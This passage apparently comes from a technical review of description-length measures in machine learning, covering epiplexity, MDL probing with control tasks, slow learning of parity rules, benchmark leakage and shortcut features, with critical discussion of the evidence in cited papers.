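Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks. They measure the model part with either the requential code or the area between the prequential loss curve and the final loss. For each compute budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. The budget must cover both repeating the training to rebuild the network and using the network to encode the data.

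Besides the flaw in subtraction, the area under the curve relies on an identity that doesn't hold when computation is limited, so even if a short program for the network exists, it might take too long to run. The requential code avoids this problem because Bob can rebuild the student in about the time it takes to train it. However, measuring the requential code length typically takes 2 to 10 times longer than measuring the area.

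The two estimates agreed fairly well on which data sets had more structure, especially when the data sets were similar. The area was usually several times larger than the requential estimate, and the coin example suggests why. The area is roughly the length the requential code would have if the teacher had finished training before the student began. Finzi and colleagues recommend the area for rough comparisons, and the requential code when accuracy matters.

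One comparison used the requential code on web text, records of chess games and small images, with networks of up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. (The size of each data set is given as 5 billion tokens in the paper's text but 1 billion in a figure caption.) Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in every case. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

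For larger data sets they used published formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the number of training tokens. With a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, about as much as it took to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, language again came first and images last. These figures rely on the area under the curve. In the limit of unlimited computation, the formulas give

S = [β/(1 − β)] × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

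where D is the number of tokens in the data set, and D₀ and β describe how the loss falls with more training data. With a typical β of 0.28, doubling the data increases epiplexity by about 65%.

### How much depends on the observer?

A smaller β means slower improvement and, for large data sets, a higher epiplexity. This raises the same concern as EDL, that a poor learner might seem to find more structure than a good one. Searching for the shortest total code partly addresses this, because a network that learns needlessly slowly has a longer total code and is rejected for a better one. But the search covers only the networks and settings that the researchers try. They used Transformers and one family of training methods, and they expect other choices to make only small corrections that wouldn't reorder clearly different data sets. The experiment with intermediate rows is a counterexample,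 because using the network differently changed the result completely.

The requential code gives an upper bound on the total code length, but the estimated epiplexity, which measures only the model part, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. A better program would shorten the total, but its model part could be longer or shorter.

The dependence on the computing budget is intentional, and chess shows why it can be useful. A short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far too long, so a realistic player has to learn openings and tactics instead. Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data. An epiplexity value must therefore be reported with its budget, and two values can be compared fairly only if their budgets match.

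### Does epiplexity predict what transfers to other tasks?

If a network learns more structure from some data, it may have more to reuse on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same chess games written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the position first, so the network had to work out which moves had led to it. The second version was harder to predict and had a higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where there was no difference. After further training, both networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

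Their evidence from language models is weaker. A method called ADO, which selects training text whose loss is falling quickly, had produced better models than ordinary sampling from a collection called the Pile, and the text it selected also had higher epiplexity. But Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that training only on the Pile's largest source, a set of web pages, worked even better than ADO. How well a selection method did depended mostly on how much it drew from this source. ADO's success on the Pile may therefore have little to do with epiplexity.

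Su and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original epiplexity paper, call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested". They trained a separate model on each of the Pile's five largest sources and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99.

They then built a method that selects text by its predicted gain in epiplexity and tested it on a more balanced collection. Average accuracy on ten tasks was as follows:

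| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | Selection by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The method beat ordinary sampling at both model sizes, but it clearly beat ADO only at the larger size. In another experiment, the researchers trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity. A model trained on the generator's text scored 76.7 on a set of language tasks, compared with 73.9 without that extra training. Text from a generator not trained for high epiplexity already raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity.

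Using epiplexity to guide training is also awkward, because estimating it requires a training run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither the two-part nor the prequential code naturally gives an easily computed signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow. Su and colleagues use approximations instead, and they leave open whether maximizing these also maximizes epiplexity.

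*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a test with more data sets, part of a search for computer programs whose output makes good training data for language models. For each program, a small network with 690,000 weights made one pass over 40,000 newly generated sequences, and the area under its loss curve gave the epiplexity. Other networks trained on a program's output and then briefly on Wikipedia text. These networks tended to predict new Wikipedia text better when the epiplexity was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The final loss on the programs' output was almost unrelated to how well they predicted that text, with a correlation of 0.08.

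Epiplexity was better at separating broad types of program than at ranking similar ones. In two of the three searches that used Wikipedia text, a program from the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the program finally selected but led to worse predictions.

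## What does description length add to probing?

A code length for a whole model or data set doesn't show what a network has learned about a particular subject, such as grammar. To find out, researchers often train a probe to predict a property from the network's internal representations, keeping the network's weights fixed. Accurate predictions can be evidence that the representations encode the property, but the probe also learns during training and may have memorized the answers.

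### When the probe learns the task by itself

One common test is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. If the representation of a word revealed only which word it was, a large probe could still label most of the text correctly by storing every word's usual tag, even though the network had learned nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that preserves all of its input.

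They therefore compare each real task with a control task. For tagging, they randomly assign each distinct word one of the 45 tags and use that tag for all its occurrences, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No rule connects the words to their tags, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) note that the best possible probe for this task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any new word.

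Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled English text, using the first context-sensitive layer of the language network ELMo:

| Probe | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
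| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes tag almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize most of the random tags. Its high tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second context-sensitive layer had lower tagging accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may be more accurate because the word itself is easier to identify from that layer, not because the layer represents parts of speech better.

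The drawback is that researchers have to search for a selective probe. Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. The most popular one, dropout, didn't reliably help, and neither did early stopping. The other four worked only with the right settings.

### Replacing accuracy with code length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) still train a probe, but they measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has only the representations. A probe that needs many examples or many precise weights makes the message longer, even if it ends up very accurate.

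They use two of the codes described earlier, the variational code and the prequential code, which they call the online code. Their training for the variational code also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. For the online code, they start with 0.1% of the tags and retrain the probe each time the number of tags roughly doubles.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The training text contains 950,028 words. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word the same representation wherever it occurs, while the representations in layers 1 and 2 depend on context.

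| Layer and task | Accuracy | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, tagging | 93.7% | 173 | 163 |
| 0, control | 96.3% | 302 | 267 |
| 1, tagging | 97.5% | 96 | 85 |
| 1, control | 91.9% | 515 | 470 |
| 2, tagging | 97.3% | 115 | 103 |
| 2, control | 89.4% | 717 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on the sentence. But the random tags take 302 kbits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. At layer 1, they take more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

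Voita and Titov conclude that at layer 0 the code length is right and the accuracy is wrong. It seems fairer to say that the two measure different things. The trained probe does predict the control tags better, but it had to learn much more to do so.

The pruned probes show this too. At layer 1, variational training left the tagging probe with 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. The control probe, trained on random tags, kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units. Counting the connections gives about 40,000 weights for the tagging probe and 307,000 for the control.

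The lengths of the two codes differ by at most about 20% throughout the table, but in Blier and Ollivier's image experiments, the variational code was two to five times as long as the online code. Voita and Titov suspect that the difference is due to the particular variational method.

### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten designs and on the real task in the other two. The online code was always shorter for the real task. Changing the random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 ranked higher by accuracy, but not their order by code length.

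The order is more stable than the lengths. At layer 0, the online code took between 163 and 173 kbits for the real tags and between 275 and 438 kbits for the control tags, so the control code was 1.7 to 2.7 times as long. All ten probes were also of the same general type, and none was linear.

The control code, too, depends on the representation as well as the probe. With the same probe, it grows from 302 kbits at layer 0 to 717 kbits at layer 2, because the higher layers make it harder to identify the word a representation stands for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a similar doubt. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. If success on a control task depended only on the probe, the probe should do equally well with any representation.

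### Why a memorized task still compresses 17-fold

Voita and Titov's reported compression rates imply that the uniform code would need about 5,100 kbits for the tags. At layer 0, the online code compresses the real tags about 30-fold and the random control tags about 17-fold. The probe had no rule to find in the control tags, so a high compression rate doesn't by itself show that the representations contain grammatical structure.

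The control tags compress because words recur. The training text contains roughly 44,000 different words, so each occurs about 22 times on average. Alice could send one tag for each word, which takes at most

44,000 × log2 45 = 242 kbits,

and Bob could then fill in every later occurrence. This table is about a twentieth as long as the uniform code. The online codes for the control task, at 275 kbits and up, are not much longer, so the probe is behaving much like the lookup table with recurring inputs in the section on prequential coding.

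The compression rate also depends on the length of the text. If the text were ten times as long but used the same words, the table would take the same number of bits and the uniform code would take ten times as many, so memorization would compress the tags more than 200-fold. (In practice, a longer text also contains new words.) Comparing compression rates between data sets would therefore be misleading without a control for each.

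Another part of the compression may come from label frequencies. In a widely used data set for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, 78% of the test labels are negative. A code that used only this frequency, and not the representations, would need 0.75 bits per label instead of 1.

The useful evidence is therefore the difference in description length between the real task and its control. At layer 0, the real tags take 129 fewer kbits to encode than the random ones, even though some words have several real tags. The probe must have used regularities that the control task lacks, such as similar representations for words with the same tag.

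Some of those 129 kbits may simply reflect the link between how common a word is and its part of speech, though. Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags according to how often each tag occurs in the text, so a rare word could easily be tagged as a preposition. In real English, most rare words are nouns, names, adjectives or numbers, and a probe can save bits by learning this. A stricter control could shuffle the real tags among words that are about equally common.

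### Comparing trained and random networks

Researchers can also leave the task unchanged and replace the network with one that has learned nothing. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's layer 0 and gave the layers above it random weights. Probes on the random layers were often surprisingly accurate, since these layers still mix information from neighbouring words. The table gives online code lengths in kbits, with accuracies in brackets, for four of their seven tasks.

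| Task | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3%) | 294 (95.7%) | 192 (97.8%) |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 (75.9%) | 1,081 (77.6%) | 570 (86.4%) |
| Semantic role | 381 (81.1%) | 365 (84.4%) | 212 (91.9%) |
| Coreference | 60 (89.9%) | 65 (90.7%) | 51 (92.9%) |

For parts of speech, the random and trained layers differ by only two points in accuracy, but the code for the random layer is 53% longer. The pattern has exceptions in coreference, where the random layer has a longer online code than layer 0. At layer 2, the variational code for coreference is slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kbits against 56.8), although the probe on the random network is less accurate.

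Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that we may not need code lengths to see such differences. They examined 17 probing data sets and found that many test items also appear in the training data. For tagging on the Penn Treebank, they report that a probe could answer 97% of test items from memory. They describe these as items that recur with only one label, but 97% is probably the share of words that recur at all. Voita and Titov's probes reached up to 97.2% on the control task with the same test set, which would be almost impossible if many more than 97% of the words had appeared in training. Some of those words must also have several tags.

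Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the recurring items and tested ordinary probes on the rest. They used BERT, a language network Google released in 2018, and a copy of it with random weights. For probes with a hidden layer, their figures imply accuracies on the full test set of about 97% for BERT and 83% for the random copy. On the remaining words, these fell to 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35.

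This is a good argument for checking the data first, which takes less work than computing a code. The check works best when we can tell which items recur. A probe may also memorize near-copies, which a search for exact matches would miss.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether code lengths can compare two representations. According to the classical formula, a simple probe with d weights adds about (d/2) log2 n bits to the code length, whatever the representation. But by that formula, a linear probe with 1,024 inputs and 45 tags would need about 458 kbits for its 46,080 weights. Voita and Titov's larger probes took at most 96 kbits for the entire layer 1 message, so the formula doesn't describe these probes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't mean their paper as a general criticism of MDL probes.

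### Is there anything for a probe to discover?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing a representation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe's loss on new data estimates an upper bound on H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. This view does not distinguish a representation that encodes the task from a probe that learns it.

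They also show that the answer is known in advance. If a network gives different representations to different sentences, as a network like BERT almost certainly does, we could in principle recover the sentence from its representations. The representations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe, not about BERT.

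Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. In 11 languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because its representations also reveal the word. Yet their estimates for parts of speech favoured BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, for example, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per tag and fastText left 0.23. BERT's representations contained the information, but the probes couldn't extract all of it from a limited number of examples.

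Code length gives a partial answer to this objection because it measures how easily a probe can extract the information. Suppose we encrypted every sentence with a fixed key. The sentences' mutual information with the tags would stay the same, but an ordinary probe would learn almost nothing, and the message would be about as long as if Alice had ignored the sentences. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction, and cite Voita and Titov on this point.

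They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, since people have to memorize the words of their language. Selectivity penalizes a probe for being able to memorize. Code length allows memorization but includes the bits it takes, so a probe can store irregular words when doing so shortens the total code.

But how easily a label can be extracted depends on the probe. Suppose a label is positive exactly when two binary features of the representation differ, and all combinations of the features are equally common. A linear probe can't express this rule, so its code would be about as long as the uniform code. A probe with a hidden layer might learn the rule from a few dozen examples. A code length therefore describes a representation and a probe together, much as epiplexity describes a data source and an observer.

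The amount of data also changed which ELMo layer had the shortest code in Whitney and colleagues' experiments. This dependence on data may still reflect something real about learning. Marty and colleagues calculated which feature of a data set gives the shortest description at each data set size, and compared this with what trained networks relied on. The networks switched features at about the same sizes as the shortest description did. However, their ideal compressor drops the old feature all at once, because each of its candidate models uses a separate set of features.

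### Does a short code predict what a network will do?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this on vision Transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects. But replacing ("patching") those parts with the corresponding parts from another image did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching could change the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

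These results concern probe accuracy, but code length has the same limitation. The length of Alice's message depends only on the representations and the labels, not on how the network later uses the representations.

Code length may still indicate what a network is likely to use after further training. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two features. The target feature always gives the right label, while the spurious feature usually occurs with the target feature but sometimes points to the wrong label. For example, a network might have to judge whether a verb agrees with its subject, in training data where the noun just before the verb is singular in every correct sentence. A network that relies only on that noun will do well until it is given an incorrect sentence with a singular noun there.

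The researchers measured an online code length for each feature, then fine-tuned the networks with different shares of examples that counted against the spurious feature, from none to half the data. They recorded the smallest share at which the network made almost no errors. Across 20 pairs of features, networks needed fewer of these examples when the target feature had a short code relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs, the network ignored the spurious feature even without any of these examples.

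The evidence is weaker than these correlations suggest. Lovering and colleagues didn't freeze the network when they measured the code lengths, so they measured how quickly the whole network could learn each feature. They then used this to predict how the same network would behave when trained on both features. The prediction is useful, but it doesn't quite test what a probe finds in fixed representations. For RoBERTa, the code length of the spurious feature alone predicted the result almost as well (−0.73).

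Some of the codes were longer than the uniform code, because networks trained on the first small blocks were overconfident. In a test with artificial sequences, one feature took 398 kbits for 200,000 yes-or-no labels, compared with 200 kbits for the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that a short code causes a network to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later reported the same preference when models learned from rewards.

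The relation can reverse after fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often predict that the second sentence follows if it is a continuous part of the first, even when it doesn't. Debiasing methods discourage this, for instance by giving less weight to training examples that a simple model already classifies correctly using the same shortcut.

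Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect whether the shortcut applied to a pair of sentences, and computed each probe's compression rate, which is the uniform code length divided by the online code length. On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the ordinary model was right 6.5% of the time and the best debiased model 57.6%, so the debiased model relied on the shortcut less. But a probe could detect the shortcut more easily in the debiased model, with a compression rate of 4.7 compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model.

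The published rates appear to be too high by a constant factor. BERT with random weights has a rate of 1.4 on these balanced yes-or-no labels, although its probes are right only 56% to 65% of the time. Probes that guessed at random would get 1.44 instead of 1 if the uniform code were measured in bits and the online code in nats. Dividing by 1.44 lowers the two rates to 2.2 and 3.3 without changing their order.

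They found the same tendency in six of seven combinations of shortcut and data set, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh had a correlation of −0.26. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models. More convincingly, when they made one debiasing method stronger in steps, the shortcut became easier to detect at each step, while other linguistic properties hardly changed in how easy they were to detect. One possible reason is that a model has to recognize when a shortcut applies in order to discount it.

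This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who compared two features before the network had learned the task. Mendelson and Belinkov measured one feature after training had determined how the model used it.

After debiasing, a short code for gender can show that a new final layer could easily use gender information that the current one doesn't use. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes models whose outputs showed little gender bias, although a probe could easily extract gender from their representations. Retraining only the final classification layer brought the bias back. Ease of extraction, as measured by code length, also correlated better with biased behaviour than a standard measure based on word associations did.

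### Probing recent models

Researchers still use MDL probes, often for narrower questions than the early work on grammar. *MultiContrievers* (2024) measured how easily a probe could extract information such as gender from models that represent documents for search. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used the online code to track gender information across the layers of language models and to examine how fine-tuning and bias mitigation affect it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used an MDL probe to test whether highlighting the supposedly important parts of a text helps predict how a language model used the text.

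A more direct approach combines code length with an intervention. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) did this for Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. It measured online code lengths for real and control tasks, then used LEACE to remove the information about a property that a linear probe could use. If the model's forecasts change after the removal, this is evidence that the model used the information, which code length alone can't provide.

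By the Chronos paper's standard, a selective probe should need at least about as many bits for the control task as the uniform code. This is reasonable when inputs don't recur. Voita and Titov's probes would fail the standard badly because they compressed the control tags 7-fold to 19-fold, but the comparison with the real tags was still informative.

Much recent probing still relies on accuracy or similar scores. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as a difference in accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks with Llama 3.1 (about 8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (about 7 billion). Its probes use internal states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state will lead to success.

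States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other connection between states and labels. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. The probes had therefore learned something about the states beyond their position. An online code with the same controls would also measure how many examples the probes needed to learn it.

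## When does code length mistake storage for structure, or structure for noise?

A code length is the number of bits a particular learner needs to encode a particular dataset. It can be long even when the labels follow a very simple rule, and short even when the learner has only stored the answers.

### Short rules that are slow to learn

Suppose each input is a string of 50 bits, and the label is the parity of the bits at three particular positions, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1s. There are C(50, 3) = 19,600 ways to choose three positions, so Alice can name the rule in 14.3 bits. Finding the rule also takes few labels, because any wrong choice of positions agrees with the labels on exactly half of all inputs. Each label therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices, and after 30 labels the chance that any survives is about 1 in 55,000.

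Gradient descent doesn't test candidate sets of positions one by one, and it has difficulty learning a parity because a partly correct set doesn't reduce the loss. If the label is the parity of the bits at three positions, a network that relies on two right positions and one wrong one predicts no better than chance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the learning signal comes from the first gradient, which, averaged over all inputs, is slightly larger for weights on the relevant positions. For a parity of k bits among n, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2) in the case it analyses. An average over m examples has random errors of about 1/√m, so the difference becomes visible only after roughly n^(k−1) examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, that is 2,500, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Until then, each label takes about one bit to encode.

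Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured how long this can last. One task was the parity of 9 bits among 18, and specifying which 9 takes 15.6 bits. After 10,000 training steps, each with 256 newly drawn examples, a small Transformer was still right only 50.0% of the time. A prequential code for those 2.56 million labels would take about 2.56 million bits, the same as the uniform code. A lookup table that gave its stored labels probability 0.99 would need only about 295,000 bits, because there are 262,144 strings of 18 bits and each came up about ten times.

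The same Transformer can learn the rule if it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples:

| Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ones at every step | 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the network stored almost all the labels and learned almost nothing about the rule. With 80,000, it had learned nothing about the rule after 10,000 steps but had learned all of it after 100,000. The next block of labels could therefore take one bit per label or almost none, depending only on how long Alice and Bob train the network.

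Code length can mislead us in either direction when a network is slow to learn a rule. If training stops while the loss is still flat, labels that follow a 15.6-bit rule look random. If training continues until the network finds the rule, the slow learning can add thousands of bits to EDL and to the area under the loss curve.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, prove a limit that helps explain the mismatch. Gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients can miss some parities unless, roughly,

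(weights × steps × examples) / (chance of success) > ½ C(n, k).

The description length of a parity is the logarithm of the number of candidates, but this limit grows with the number of candidates, not its logarithm. Specifying a parity of 4 out of 300 input bits takes 28.3 bits, only about twice as many as for a parity of 3 out of 50, yet there are almost 17,000 times as many candidates.

The formula also suggests that one resource can replace another. In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks could learn parities from fewer examples. They think this is because a wide network is more likely to contain a few units whose random starting weights suit the task. A wider network would then give a shorter code for the same labels, although the rule behind them is unchanged.

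Even training on noise can shorten the code. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a parity of 6 bits among 20. Learning took more than 2,000 steps when every step used all 1,048,576 possible inputs, but 1,500 steps with a fixed sample of 16,384. They attribute the difference to accidental imbalances in the small sample, which make the second layer's weights grow faster and so speed up learning in the first layer. Training on a small data set with random labels gave a comparable speedup, so a learner can get better at finding a rule without receiving any information about it.

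When a code stays close to the uniform code, we know only that this learner found no structure. Trying a different learner is a simple check. Paren also trained plain fully connected networks with about a thirty-fifth as many weights as the Transformer. These networks reliably learned parities of up to 11 of 22 bits from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. We can also plant a rule of known length in similar data and count the bits a learner takes to find it.

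Slow learning isn't always a sign of error. The rules of chess are short too, but a player with limited time really does have a lot to learn. A parity is different because anyone who knows the positions can apply it almost instantly. (With pseudorandom data, there is also a short rule, but no fast learner can find it.)

### Labels the learner has seen before

Labels that a network can only memorize take many bits in a prequential code, because the network has to encode each label before training on it. But a pretrained network may have already trained on those labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines code length as a function of the starting weights, the data and the training algorithm. The sender and receiver share the starting weights before any message is sent, so information already in those weights adds nothing to the code length.

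Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, so a uniform code takes 2,000 bits to encode the answers. If a language model's pretraining text included the answer key, the model might give every correct answer probability 0.99, which would reduce the total to 14.5 bits. A model that had mastered the subject and was equally confident would give the same total, so the code length doesn't show whether a model has stored the answers or learned the subject.

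The counting argument doesn't apply here because it requires someone to choose the code before seeing the labels, and pretraining shaped this code after the answers were public. Even if the answer key had been random, the model could have stored it and encoded it just as briefly, so a large saving is no longer evidence of structure.

A partial leak is harder to notice. If the model has memorized 300 leaked answers and guesses the other 700, the message takes 1,404 bits, the same as for a model that has learned a little about every question and gives each correct answer probability 0.378. But in the first case, 300 questions take almost no bits and the rest take 2 bits each, while in the second, every question takes 1.4 bits. Two such groups could also mean that the model has learned one topic and not the others, so we would have to check whether the questions with short codes share a topic.

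The most direct control is a set of new questions, written after the model's training data were collected. A model that has only stored the old answers needs 2 bits for each new one. If we use the new questions as the held-out data, its EDL on the old test is

14.5 − 2,000 = −1,985 bits,

and a value this far below zero is a clear warning. If the held-out questions leaked as well, EDL is zero, just as it would be for a model that had mastered the subject.

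But the new questions may be harder than the old ones. We can correct for this with a second model that predates both tests. Suppose this older model takes 1.5 bits per question on the old test and 1.6 on the new one, while the model we are checking takes 0.4 and 1.3. The older model's increase of 0.1 bits is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. The other model's increase is 0.9 bits, so 0.8 bits remain unexplained.

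Comparing question orders can also help detect whether the questions leaked into the pretraining text. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should predict the questions about equally well in any other order. For such a model, the chance that the published order gives a shorter code than all of 999 random orders is 1 in 1,000. This test can miss a leak if the pretraining text contained the questions in a different order. Newly drawn random labels, as in a control task, can't have leaked, so they show how much code length the learner can save by memorizing during the measurement.

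A short code that reflects earlier learning correctly measures how much a model still had to learn from fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how much structure the labels contain. The loss before fine-tuning doesn't show how much the model already knew, because, as the EDL paper points out, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can perform equally badly at first.

### The cheapest regularity may be a shortcut

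A learner that starts from random weights can still find a regularity that we didn't want it to use. Water birds usually appear in front of water, for example, so a classifier can label most bird photographs correctly from the background alone. Marty and colleagues use description length to predict when a network will rely on such a shortcut.

Their theory gives each candidate model a fixed cost and a cost per label. If describing the model takes L bits and each label then takes an average of ℓ bits, n labels take L + nℓ bits. A shortcut has a low fixed cost but leaves more uncertainty in each label. The better rule gives a shorter total once n exceeds

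(L_rule − L_shortcut) / (ℓ_shortcut − ℓ_rule).

Marty and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to decide whether each digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments, and the second reversed the link between colour and label.

In the first experiment, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels. Encoding a label using only colour therefore takes 0.81 bits. The shape of the digit determined the label completely. If learning the shapes takes 2,000 bits more than learning the colour rule, the shapes give a shorter code after about 2,470 labels.

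The second experiment made storage useful. The environments were equally common, so colour alone predicted nothing. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that recognized the digits perfectly still needed 0.61 bits per label. They also replaced each image's rightmost column of pixels with a watermark drawn from its environment's 50 random patterns. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could tell which environment an image came from and then read its label from the colour without error.

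The watermark solution is largely a lookup table, but with enough images it gives the shortest code. It saves 0.61 bits per label, or 61,000 bits on 100,000 images, while the table stays the same size. This is the right choice by the standard of description length, because the watermarks recur in new images from the same source. A network that relied on them would perform poorly on images with new watermarks, even though the shapes of the digits would still be useful.

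Marty and colleagues estimated the fixed code length for each feature by training networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features, then subtracting the final network's code length from the prequential code length. For the code length per label, they used the loss on held-out images from the original data. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network may recognize digits only roughly. For each amount of data, they then looked for the candidate with the shortest total code.

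Separately, they trained new networks on the original data and shuffled one feature at a time across the test images. The more accuracy fell, the more the network relied on that feature. They recorded the amount of data at which a second feature became more important than the first.

The networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermarks in the second. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and making the shapes less reliable did the same for the second. Larger watermark banks delayed the second switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal and had a Pearson correlation of 0.976.

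More data therefore led the networks to stop using the colour shortcut, but even more data led them to use the watermarks. They relied on the shapes most at intermediate amounts of data. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes keep a network using the more robust feature.

The evidence for their theory is good within this benchmark, but narrower than the correlation might suggest. The predictions and observations both come from the same kind of small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The fixed part of the code length measures how slowly this network learns a feature by itself. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed on separate features predicts which feature the network will use when they compete, but not that networks prefer short descriptions in a sense independent of how they learn.

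In one of Paren's experiments with parities, a single rule predicted every label, while each of five simpler rules was right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the Transformers and the plain networks both fitted about 99.9% of the training labels. But in most versions of the task, they had trouble using the reliable rule once it was a parity of at least 5 of the 10 bits, and stored individual answers instead. Naming that parity takes only 8 bits, so a two-part code with a list of parities would select it after a few dozen labels.

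The benchmark's features are also easy to separate. In photographs, a bird's shape, its background and the lighting may each predict part of the label and interact. Marty and colleagues recognize that a learner may then combine several features, with no clear switching point to predict.

Pretraining may also help by reducing the number of bits needed to learn a robust rule. If the fixed number of extra bits needed to describe the digit shapes fell from 2,000 to 500, the first switch would come after about 620 labels instead of 2,470. Prior knowledge could therefore reduce the advantage of a shortcut, even though it also makes code lengths harder to interpret.

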